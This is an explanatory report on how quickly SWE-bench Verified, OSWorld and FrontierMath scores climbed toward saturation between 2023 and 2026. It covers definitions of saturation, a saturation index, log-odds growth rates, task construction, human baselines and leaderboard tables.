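# How fast agentic software, computer-use and research-mathematics benchmarks saturated

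## What saturation means and how its pace is measured

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. A program or a judge marks each attempt, and a model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. MMLU, for instance, has multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions that specialists can answer but most other people cannot.

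A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that their scores bunch together and no longer show which model is better. The ceiling is the highest score a perfect solver could get, which is 100% if all the tasks are sound and lower if some have wrong answer keys or unfair checks. MMLU has become saturated. Several models now score above 90% on it, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that it separates the top models less well as a result.

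Between 2023 and 2025 researchers built harder tests that were supposed to last longer, including SWE-bench (repairing software), OSWorld (operating a computer) and FrontierMath (mathematics up to research level). These tests are no longer hard for the best models. By September 2026 the best model had reached 97% on the most widely used version of SWE-bench, and Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, lists a best score of 100% on that test's hardest tier. How fast this was depends a good deal on what counts as saturation, and on how to compare a benchmark where scores started near zero with one where they started halfway up the scale.

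### Many steps and hard content

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each SWE-bench task starts from an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) that programmers have already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own change. The model isn't shown the tests that decide the result. Its change must pass the tests that failed on the old code without breaking those that already passed. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the originals for unclear wording and unfair tests.

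In OSWorld, the model operates a full desktop through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, scripts then inspect the results, such as files, application settings and database contents.

Both are agentic benchmarks, in which the model acts over many steps in a software environment and the grader checks the result. A language model only produces output, so another program has to give it tools, keep its memory and run the loop of steps. Engineers call this program a scaffold, or harness. An agentic score measures the model and scaffold together, so changing the scaffold can change the score considerably. Vals AI, an independent testing company, ran a *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard until it archived the test. On that leaderboard, GPT 5.5 has 82.6% with a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line, and 76.4% with Codex, OpenAI's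 own coding program.

FrontierMath, by contrast, is a fixed set of problems, each with a short answer that a program can check. A model may write and run code while working on a problem, but only the final answer counts. The format is similar to GPQA's, but the questions are much harder and the model has tools.

A task that takes many steps is not necessarily difficult, though people often confuse these two properties. SWE-bench Verified illustrates the difference. Vals AI sorts its 500 tasks by the time a human engineer would need. Of these, 194 take less than 15 minutes, another 261 take less than an hour, and only three take more than four hours, so about nine in ten are under an hour's work for a professional. A research-level mathematics problem, by contrast, may be far beyond that professional even if its answer is one line long.

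The same pattern appears in the scores of a single model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), published with the model of that name in February 2026, reports scores of 94.3% on GPQA Diamond and 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI reports that the model scored 27% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Its score on the agentic test, SWE-bench Verified, therefore falls between its scores on two question-and-answer tests. The number of actions in an environment cannot explain the low FrontierMath scores, and an explanation of how long SWE-bench or OSWorld took to saturate may not apply to FrontierMath.

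### When a benchmark counts as saturated

Writers on benchmarks use "saturated" in several senses, and a test can be saturated in one sense but not in another.

One common yardstick is the human baseline, the score that people reached on the same tasks under stated conditions. It ties a model's score to something outside the test. But Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, reject it as a definition of saturation because good baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured, and because models can still differ after passing one. For example, in the April 2026 system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared three models that scored 72.7%, 75.0% and 79.6% on OSWorld. All three scored above the people in the benchmark's original human test, yet they were about seven points apart, and the best was still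 about 20 points below a perfect score.

A fixed threshold is easier to apply. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) treats scores above 90% as the zone where a benchmark loses its ability to distinguish between models. But 90% means different things on different tests. If faulty tasks cap scores at 88%, no model will reach the threshold, even if the test is no longer useful. And on a test without faulty tasks, going from 90% to 97% removes seven of every ten remaining errors, which is a substantial improvement.

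Anthropic's engineers call a test saturated once an agent passes every task that can be solved. This is the cleanest of the definitions in principle, but nobody knows beforehand which tasks can be solved. The engineers themselves guessed badly when they described SWE-bench Verified as nearing saturation at a little over 80%.

Akhtar and colleagues start from whether a benchmark can still distinguish the best models, which is what matters to its users. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and approaching the ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, they call it stagnated. Stagnation may occur because all current models share a weakness or because the measurement is noisy. A better model can still score clearly higher on a stagnated benchmark, but not on a saturated one, where scores have almost no room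 to rise.

Organizations may stop reporting a benchmark for reasons other than saturation, so a missing score is poor evidence that the benchmark is saturated. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, mainly because it had found faulty tests and leaked solutions, while Vals AI cited saturation when it dropped the benchmark later that year. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment* points out that developers may also leave out a test because it is expensive to run or makes their model look bad.

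### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues express how indistinguishable a benchmark's top scores are as a number between 0 and 1, which they compute for 60 benchmarks, including SWE-bench and FrontierMath. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) has since used the same measure with the same settings. Calculating it requires only the number of tasks and the five highest scores, s₁ down to s₅, written as fractions.

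It begins with the uncertainty of a single score. If a model has a true success rate s and faces n tasks, its measured score will wobble around s by chance, and the usual size of the wobble is the standard error, √(s(1 − s)/n). Akhtar and colleagues replace n with an effective size, n^0.5:

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n^0.5 )

A benchmark with 500 tasks has an effective size of about 22.4. The reduction is this large because the 60 benchmarks studied range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the true n, the largest benchmarks would have almost no measured uncertainty and would rarely count as saturated.

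The uncertainty of the gap between the best model and the fifth-best combines the two standard errors:

SE_Δ = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

Dividing the gap by this gives the normalised range, R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE_Δ, which measures how large the spread at the top is compared with the noise. The index is then

S = exp(−R²)

When the five scores are identical, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap becomes larger than the noise, S falls quickly towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call values from 0.7 to 0.9 high saturation and values of 0.9 or above very high.

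SWE-bench Verified is a good test case because its scores first bunched together and then spread out. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record of 80.9% on 24 November 2025, according to There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, a list of published results. Google DeepMind's comparison of February 2026 adds Claude Opus 4.6 at 80.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80.6%, GPT-5.2 at 80.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 79.6%. The gap from first to fifth is 0.013 and SE_Δ is 0.119, so R is 0.11 and S is 0.99. Using other scores changes S little. Including MiniMax M2.5, at 80.2%, would push Sonnet out of the top five and leave S at 0.99. Vals AI's own runs of models from those months, all in one scaffold, range from 76.4% to 78.8% and give an S of 0.96.

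By this measure the benchmark was effectively saturated. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. The fifth-best score was now 80.0%, so the gap between first and fifth widened to 0.139 and S dropped to 0.14. By September other developers had caught up. The top five scores on Vals AI's leaderboard ranged from 95.4% to 97.0%, and S was back at 0.92.

| SWE-bench Verified | Best score | Fifth-best | R | S | S with the true n of 500 |
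|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026, developers' figures | 80.9% | 79.6% | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 80.0% | 1.41 | 0.14 | under 0.001 |
| September 2026, Vals AI | 97.0% | 95.4% | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.17 |

The February and September values are nearly the same, but the situations were different. In February the benchmark had stagnated, and one new model was enough for scores to start rising again. In September the leading models had at most 3% to 5% of the tasks left to gain, so both conditions for saturation held. The index does not distinguish these cases because it has no term for the distance to the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues substitute the best score so far for the ceiling, so the leading model is at the ceiling by definition. They acknowledge that stagnation and saturation are hard to distinguish in practice.

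At the time, even the people closest to SWE-bench Verified could not tell whether scores had reached their ceiling. OpenAI observed in February that the record had moved only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and asked whether the remaining failures reflected the models or the dataset. In a LessWrong discussion of the *Claude Mythos system card preview*, one writer admitted having thought it clear that scores would level off well below 100%, and having doubted that 93.9% was possible. Leaked solutions may account for some of the jump to 93.9%, although Mythos still led Opus 4.6 after Anthropic tried to screen out memorised tasks. A high index at 80% is therefore weak grounds for concluding that a benchmark can no longer measure progress, unless inspection also shows that the unsolved tasks cannot be solved.

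The last column of the table is a reason for caution about the index. With an effective size of 22, the gap between first and fifth place would have to reach about 19 points to be significant at the conventional 95% level, and even the April jump falls short of that. With all 500 tasks counted, a gap of four points would be enough. When Akhtar and colleagues compared their results under the two settings, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category. The index is therefore more useful for ranking benchmarks by how closely their leaders are bunched than for classifying any one of them.

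### Measuring the speed of the climb

Percentage points are a poor measure of speed because scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve over time, rising slowly near the bottom and top and quickly in the middle. A five-point gain therefore means less at 50% than at 90%. The usual remedy is to convert scores to log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is the share of tasks solved. A model that solves 80% of tasks, for example, has odds of 4 to 1, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4. If the S-shaped curve is logistic, this conversion turns it into a straight line. On this scale, the step from 10% to 20% is as long as the step from 80% to 90%, and twice as long as the step from 50% to 60%.

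The log-odds rate r is the change in this quantity per month, where s is the best score to date:

r = [ ln(s₂/(1 − s₂)) − ln(s₁/(1 − s₁)) ] / (months between the two scores)

Here s₁ and s₂ are an earlier and a later record. If r is constant, it determines a benchmark's lifetime, the time its record takes to climb from 10% to 90%. The log-odds are −ln 9 at 10% and ln 9 at 90%, a difference of 2 ln 9, or about 4.39, so the climb takes 4.39/r months. At a rate of 0.2 a month, that is about 22 months.

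This choice has some theoretical support. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models a score as an S-shaped function of α(C − D), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. With the standard logistic curve, the log-odds of the score are α(C − D). Suppose the best model's capability grows by a steady amount g each month. Then r = αg, which does not depend on D. If this formula is right, scores on a harder benchmark start rising later but do not rise more slowly. A wide spread of difficulty does slow the rise, because models solve easy tasks early and hard ones late, whereas they solve tasks of similar difficulty nearly all at once. This is a strong claim, and it depends on treating capability as one number, an assumption the paper acknowledges is false but adopts for simplicity.

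The rate can mislead over short windows because records arrive in jumps. In OpenAI's six-month window, the record rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, which gives r = 0.058 and a 10%-to-90% time of 75 months. Extending the window by six weeks to include the 93.9% record of April 2026 raises r to 0.22 and shortens the time to 20 months. The rate also exaggerates small gains near the ceiling. Solving three more tasks out of 500 raises the log-odds by 0.02 at a score of 50%, but by 0.19 when the score goes from 96.4% to 97.0%.

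If faulty tasks put a ceiling c, below 100%, on the score any solver can get, the measure of progress becomes the share of the attainable score, s/c, and the log-odds become ln(s/(c − s)). If c was 0.85 during OpenAI's six months, discussed above, the same scores give a rate of 0.163 instead of 0.058, and the time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling falls from 75 months to 27. On that assumption, the ceiling explains most of the apparent slowdown.

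The 93.9% result showed that the assumption was wrong. Estimates of c from the shape of a curve have been wrong elsewhere too. Krakauer fitted S-shaped curves to record scores up to December 2025 and estimated ceilings of 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond, but Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the GPQA Diamond estimate two months later. Several months of slow progress look much the same whether the tasks or the models are the cause, so estimating c requires evidence from the tasks themselves.

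## SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified scores, 2023 to 2026

### How the tasks work

SWE-bench's tasks come from GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code. A programmer who wants to change a project there submits a pull request, a bundle of edits that the project's maintainers can merge or reject. To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's tests.

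The researchers then ran each pull request's tests twice, once on the old code and once with the rest of the pull request's edits applied. They kept a pull request as a task only if at least one test failed the first time and passed the second, which left 2,294 tasks. Each task also has a median of 51 other tests that check that everything else still works. A model must pass all of a task's tests to solve it.

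In an average task, the issue is 195 words long and the project has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code. The original human fix, which researchers call the gold patch, changes only 33 lines. Much of the work is therefore finding the right place to edit.

One task comes from Sphinx, which generates documentation for Python code. According to the issue, a Sphinx extension misformatted the heading "Other Parameters" when a particular setting was on. The human fix made the responsible function check the setting and, if it was on, format the section like ordinary parameters. Jimenez and colleagues gave the issue and the relevant code to SWE-Llama, a model they had trained for such repairs. SWE-Llama edited the right function, but its version behaved as if the setting were always on. It failed the task because one of the hidden tests generates documentation with the setting off and checks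 it against the correct text.

### The original set: from 2% to 20%

Claude 2, the best model in the October 2023 SWE-bench paper, solved 1.96% of the tasks. It had no tools, so it could not run code. A keyword search chose some of the project's files, and the model had to write a finished patch from those files and the issue. When the search could return up to 27,000 tokens (word fragments) of code, it found none of the files that needed editing in almost half of the tasks.

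Poor search explains only part of the low score. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the human fix had changed, it solved 4.8% of the tasks, and 5.9% when they also cut those files down to the lines around the fix. The model also had trouble with the patch format, and only 43% of its patches in the main experiment would apply to the code. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, reached 3.79% with the same keyword search.

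Scores rose much faster once models could work as agents, opening files and running commands over many steps. The SWE-bench team's own agent, SWE-agent, scored 12.47%. By 5 August 2024 the best agents had reached 20%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Scores had risen from 1.96% to 20% in ten months, or by about 0.25 log-odds a month.

Better models explain only part of that rise. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early search-based scaffold and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR. The 2% starting point understates what the models of 2023 could have done with better scaffolds. Some of the failures behind that score were also on tasks that no model could reasonably have solved.

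### Why OpenAI made Verified

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well its models could act on their own, as part of its policy on severe risks, but its staff found that the test underestimated the models' abilities. One task starts from a complaint that a function in the library scikit-learn ignores its "copy" option. To pass the hidden test, the function must warn that the option is going away, using the exact wording that the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model cannot see. Even a model that understood the complaint perfectly would therefore have almost no chance of passing.

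To remove such tasks, OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks picked at random from the 2,294. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI excluded a task if any of these ratings was 2 or 3. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. With some other problems included, OpenAI excluded 68.3% of the tasks.

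From the roughly 540 tasks that remained, OpenAI kept as many as possible that would take an engineer over an hour, then chose others at random to reach 500. A typical good task is a bug report for the algebra library SymPy. The report includes an expression that crashes one of the library's functions, and the hidden test checks that the function now handles that expression correctly.

The selection alone doubled scores. GPT-4o, running in a scaffold called Agentless, solved 16% of the original set and 33.2% of Verified. This is a gain of 0.96 in log-odds, about as much as the leading score on Verified later gained in six months. Joining the two sets into one curve therefore overstates progress by roughly half a year.

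GPT-4o's score doubled on Verified, which removed faulty tasks, and the larger share of short tasks is too small a change to explain the increase. About 78% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer under an hour, compared with 91% of Verified. This change would matter most if GPT-4o had solved none of the longer tasks. It would then have needed to solve 20.6% of the shorter ones to score 16% overall, and raising their share to 91% would bring the total to only 19%. This calculation ignores any shift among the tasks under an hour, some of which take only a few minutes. OpenAI avoided this problem by comparing scores within each difficulty level, and they were still higher on Verified.

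Some of the excluded tasks were solvable, however. If GPT-4o would have solved 33.2% of all the acceptable tasks, these would have contributed 10.5 points of its 16% score on the original set. The other 5.5 points must then have come from the kind of task that the reviewers excluded, which implies that GPT-4o solved about 8% of those. OpenAI thought the filter was probably too strict, but accepted this to have more confidence in the remaining tasks.

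### Verified scores, 2024 to 2026

The table gives the leading scores that developers reported for their own models. It leaves out results from running many attempts in parallel and choosing among them. The last column gives the same model's score from Vals AI, which used one minimal scaffold for every model it tested.

| Date | Model | Developer's score | Who ran the test | Vals AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
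| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% | OpenAI | not listed |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% | OpenAI, on 477 tasks | 69.0% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | Anthropic | 76.4% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | Anthropic | not listed |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | Anthropic | 95.0%, as Claude Fable 5 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | Anthropic, mean of five runs | 97.0% |

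The June figure comes from R&D World (2026), which compiled it from Anthropic's system cards. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

Scores rose from 33.2% to 74.9% in the first year, or 0.15 log-odds a month. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* follows nine results that Anthropic reported between October 2024 and February 2026. In the steep part of that series, each result was 9 to 16 points above the one before. The series starts with Claude 3 Opus at 22.0%, well below GPT-4o's score when Verified launched, so it makes the climb look steeper than it was for the best models overall.

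By August 2025 the leading developers' scores were very close. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 74.5% on 5 August (TestingCatalog, *Anthropic rolls out Claude Opus 4.1 with 74.5% SWE-bench score*, 2025), and GPT-5 scored 74.9% the same month. The 0.4-point lead means little because OpenAI ran GPT-5 on only 477 of the 500 tasks. If GPT-5 had failed the other 23, its score would have been about 71.5%. The true effect was probably much smaller, since Epoch AI calculated that leaving out 16 troublesome tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score by 0.1 points.

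Scores then plateaued. Neowin's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.5* reported that model's November 2025 score as a record, and no model clearly beat it for more than four months. Keenable lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 81.42% in February 2026, but There's AI For That lists it at 80.8%, a difference of about three tasks. Other developers had caught up by then or did so soon after. Steel's leaderboard puts Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.5, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Plus, which come from six companies, between 78.8% and 80.6%.

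In Vals AI's runs, these six models' scores range from 73.4% to 78.8%, three times the spread in the developers' own figures. Some of the clustering near 80% therefore seems to come from how each company ran the test, so it is not good evidence that the six models independently reached the same limit.

The second rise began on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview's score of 93.9%. In the developers' figures the rise looks like a single large jump, but Vals AI's leaderboard has no entry for that model. Scores for the models Vals AI did test rose more gradually, from 78.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 82.6% for GPT 5.5, 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 97.0% for Claude Opus 5. By September, high scores had also become cheap. GLM 5.3 Flash solved 92.0% of the tasks for about two cents each.

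From August 2025 to July 2026, the log-odds of the leading developer score rose by 0.18 a month, slightly faster than in the year before, even though this period includes the months when the score stalled near 80%. This is weak evidence that progress sped up, because the log-odds scale exaggerates gains near 100% and leaked solutions may have helped. There is also no sign of a lasting slowdown, and the stall looks more like a long gap between two large improvements.

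Anthropic has since followed OpenAI in dropping SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, still gives the 96.0% score in the table. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports three other versions of SWE-bench and omits Verified without comment.

### Developers' figures and common scaffolds

Developers choose their own scaffolds, so their scores don't compare models under equal conditions. Until the spring of 2026, Vals AI's results were usually lower than the developers' own, often by two to six points and sometimes by much more. For example, its developer reported 80.4% for Qwen 3.7 Max, and Vals AI reported 68.8%. The gap has closed for the strongest models. Both sources report 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, and Claude Opus 5 scored a point higher in Vals AI's run than in Anthropic's.

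Two other organisations also test models in a common scaffold. One is the SWE-bench team, whose Bash Only leaderboard uses the same minimal scaffold as Vals AI. The two sets of results agree well where they can be compared. GPT-5 Mini, for instance, scored 59.9% on Bash Only and 60.8% on Vals AI's leaderboard, a difference of four or five tasks.

Epoch AI runs 484 of the tasks with a slightly richer scaffold that has file-editing tools as well as a command line. It cuts off network access and deletes the project's later history so that models can't look up the human fix. In February 2026 Epoch AI overhauled its scaffold, test environments and token limits, which raised scores significantly. Its results from before and after that month aren't directly comparable, because much of the apparent improvement in the middle of the plateau came from the way Epoch AI ran the test.

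### Short tasks and long ones

OpenAI's reviewers estimated that about nine in ten SWE-bench Verified tasks would take under an hour. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) compares these estimates with the size of the human fixes, which change an average of five lines in tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, 14 lines in those estimated at 15 minutes to an hour, and 50 lines in those estimated at one to four hours.

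The tasks are small because the researchers chose pull requests that fix one issue, come with their own tests and have a clear description. About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, and nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django. Large new features and vague requests, which take up much of an engineer's time, are rare.

The time estimates are rough, and probably too low. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had engineers carry out six of the tasks. Four that were estimated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six tasks are too few to correct the whole scale, and nobody recorded how well the engineers knew the projects. The estimates are also not a human baseline, because they assume an engineer who can find the solution, and OpenAI expected a typical engineer to fail some of the tasks.

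Still, the estimates predict quite well which tasks models fail. Vals AI breaks down its results by the reviewers' time bands:

| Model | Under 15 minutes (194 tasks) | 15 minutes to 1 hour (261 tasks) | 1 to 4 hours (42 tasks) | All 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 48% | 14% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5 | 84% | 65% | 26% | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88% | 75% | 40% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 88% | 74% | 88.6% |
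| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 97% | 90% | 97.0% |

The middle columns leave out the three tasks of more than four hours because each one changes the score for that group by 33 points. The one-to-four-hour group is also small, with each task worth 2.4 points.

GPT-5 solved 84% of the shortest tasks but only 26% of those taking one to four hours. For Claude Opus 5, the gap between these groups is eight points. The longer tasks improved most, but there are too few of them to have much effect on the total. Claude Opus 4.5, the record holder during the plateau, failed 118 tasks in Vals AI's run, about 65 of which took 15 minutes to an hour. Tasks of that length also accounted for over half of the second rise, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 5.

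Among the best models, task length no longer reliably predicts failure. The August 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Pro solved all 45 tasks that take more than an hour but failed 18 shorter ones. Those failures probably have causes other than length, and unfair tests are an obvious candidate.

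## OSWorld and other computer-use tests, 2024 to 2026

Unlike SWE-bench, OSWorld requires a model to operate a computer through its screen, which the best models of early 2024 could barely do. Two years later, the leading systems scored well above the people who had tried the same tasks.

### How an OSWorld task works

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, compiled 369 tasks for Ubuntu Linux from forums, tutorials, how-to videos and other sources, including 84 tasks from earlier benchmarks. The programs include the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice word processor and spreadsheet, and the image editor GIMP. There are 268 tasks that need one application and 101 that need several. Thirty tasks are impossible, usually because the software lacks the feature the user wants, and the correct response is to report that the task can't be done.

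Each task runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can reset to a saved state. One task starts with a spreadsheet open at 260% zoom. The user has trouble clicking the right cell because the cells are too big, and asks to zoom out a little. The model receives this request and a screenshot, then outputs a line of Python that moves the mouse, clicks at specific coordinates or types. The virtual machine carries out the action and returns a new screenshot. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or impossible, or runs out of steps. A script then checks the machine and passes the attempt if the zoom level has gone down.

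The script doesn't check how the model reached the result. It also accepts any lower zoom level. Epoch AI, which reviewed all the tasks in 2025, noticed that shrinking the sheet to an unreadable 10% would pass. Other checks are stricter. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 checking functions, including ones that compare a finished spreadsheet with a correct copy or look for cookies that the model should have deleted.

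Most tasks are short. Epoch AI cites a count in which the median task needs at least six actions, such as clicks and text entries, and only 12% need more than 20. Filling the background of an open image with green takes six actions. One of the longest tasks, marking a set of multiple-choice exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet, takes 104.

### The human baseline

The human baseline of 72.36% comes from computer science students who attempted every task. They had basic computer skills but had not seen the tasks or the software before. Their median time per task was just under two minutes, though many tasks took 15 minutes or more. Someone who edits images in GIMP every day would presumably do better, but Xie and colleagues did not test experts.

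The students solved 85% of the tasks that took under a minute, 81% of those that took one to three minutes and 50% of the longer ones. More than half of their failures were on the longer tasks. However, these groups are based on how long people needed, so some tasks may count as long only because a student got stuck.

Epoch AI assumes that unclear instructions, low motivation and faulty tasks all contributed to the students' failures. The benchmark's makers have since repaired many of the tasks but still compare models with the old figure of about 72%. People might well score higher on the repaired tasks. A model that scores above 72% has therefore matched novices on short tasks, some of them faulty, which is a much weaker result than matching an experienced office worker.

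The human baseline also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Xie and colleagues tested people under the same conditions on 100 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks done entirely in a web browser. People solved 88% of those 100 tasks, with a median time of 35 seconds. A model that scored 80% on both benchmarks would beat the human baseline on OSWorld but not on WebArena.

Similar tests exist for Windows, which far more people use than Ubuntu. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) has 154 tasks in a real Windows system. Xie and colleagues also adapted 43 of their own tasks for Windows. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, scored 2.55% on them, compared with 4.88% on Ubuntu. With only 43 tasks, 2.55% is about one success, so the comparison shows little except that the model did poorly on both systems.

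### The starting point in 2024

GPT-4 had the best score at OSWorld's launch, 12.24%, without using screenshots. It worked from the accessibility tree, a text list of the windows, buttons and other elements on screen, with their positions. The best score for a model given only screenshots was 5.8%. Today's leading general models also work from screenshots, so their progress should be measured from about 6%.

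Even these low scores overstate the early models' ability. Because 30 of the 369 tasks are impossible, a program that gave up on every task would have scored 8.1%, beating 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input that Xie and colleagues tried.

The early models' most common error was clicking in the wrong place. This happened in more than three-quarters of a sample of 550 failed attempts by agents based on GPT-4V, often after the model had described the right steps. The models' scores also varied much more by type of task than people's did. The students scored between 70% and 75% on every type, whereas GPT-4 solved 27% of the tasks in GIMP and the code editor VS Code but only 3% of those that involved several applications.

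### The original set and OSWorld-Verified

OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent raised the record on the original tasks to 38.1% in January 2025. The model processed what OpenAI called "raw pixel data" and used a virtual mouse and keyboard. By mid-July the best listed score was 45.2%.

On 28 July 2025, XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains OSWorld, released OSWorld-Verified, a new version with about 300 repairs. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reported a best result of 60.76% on the new version and described the benchmark as far from saturated.

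Scores on the two versions are not comparable, even with a fixed correction. According to a comment on the forecasting site Mantic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26% to 28% on the original and about 36% on OSWorld-Verified, while OpenAI's agent fell from 32.6% to about 31% with the same number of steps. The OpenAI comparison is less reliable because the company may have changed the model between the tests.

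Many people still call the new version OSWorld, which adds to the confusion. Anthropic had to correct its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to specify OSWorld-Verified. XLANG Lab also revised the new version, changing about another 10% of the instructions by the time Epoch AI reviewed it later in 2025.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

XLANG Lab's official *OSWorld* page divides systems into three types. General models can operate a computer among many other things. Specialised models are trained only for computer use. Composite agents, which XLANG Lab calls agentic frameworks, organise one or more models into a workflow, often with one model planning and another finding where to click.

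The official results from July 2025 onwards come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of XLANG Lab's ranking. Steel.dev compiled the developers' own figures.

| Date | Version | System | Type | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Original | GPT-4, with accessibility tree | General | 12.24% | Benchmark's makers |
| January 2025 | Original | Computer-Using Agent | Specialised | 38.1% | OpenAI |
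| July 2025 | Verified | Claude Sonnet 4 | General | 43.9% | Official leaderboard |
| August 2025 | Verified | CoACT-1 | Composite | 60.8% | Official leaderboard |
| September 2025 | Verified | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 61.4% | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | Verified | OSAgent | Specialised | 76.3% | The AGI Company |
| December 2025 | Verified | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | Composite | 72.6% | Official leaderboard |
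| February 2026 | Verified | Claude Opus 4.6 | General | 72.7% | Anthropic |
| March 2026 | Verified | GPT-5.4 | General | 75.0% | OpenAI |
| April 2026 | Verified | Claude Mythos Preview | General | 79.6% | Anthropic |
| July 2026 | Verified | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Composite | 90.2% | Official leaderboard |
| August 2026 | Verified | Claude Fable 5 | General | 86.0% | Official leaderboard |
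| August 2026 | Verified | Qwen3.8-Max | General | 86.1% | Alibaba |

On OSWorld-Verified, the best general model's score rose from 43.9% to 86.0% in a year, or 0.17 log-odds a month. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose at almost the same rate, 0.18 a month, over nearly the same period. Composite agents started higher and improved a little more slowly, at 0.15 a month.

It is hard to say exactly when systems passed the human baseline. OSAgent was the first to report a higher score, in October 2025, but its developer had trained it on OSWorld's virtual machines. It also does not appear in Yutori's copy of the official ranking. Agent S3, choosing among ten attempts, passed the baseline in December by a quarter of a point, which is less than one task. Claude Opus 4.6 was the first general model to pass it, by about one task.

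With roughly 360 tasks, chance alone typically shifts a score near 72% by about two points, and the human score has the same uncertainty. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview beat the human score by seven points, the first lead by a general model too large to attribute to chance.

General models have improved much less since then than the table suggests. In June Anthropic reported new results from a revised scaffold, with a repaired zoom tool and a limit of 128,000 tokens per turn. On this scaffold, the unchanged Mythos Preview scored 85.4% and its successor, Claude Mythos 5, scored 85.0%, so the apparent five-point gain between the two models came from the scaffold.

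Claude Sonnet 4.6's score varied considerably with the setup. It scored 72.1% on the official leaderboard, 78.5% in Anthropic's revised scaffold and 81.5% as part of a composite agent called Pointer. These scores range from just below the human baseline to nine points above it.

As of October 2026, the highest score Steel.dev listed was Qwen3.8-Max's 86.1%. The top five models, counting Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as one, are within about four points of each other, which gives a saturation index of 0.89. Whether this is saturation or stagnation depends on how many of the remaining tasks a perfect solver could pass. The 90.2% score shows that the ceiling is at least that high, so general models have at least four points left to gain.

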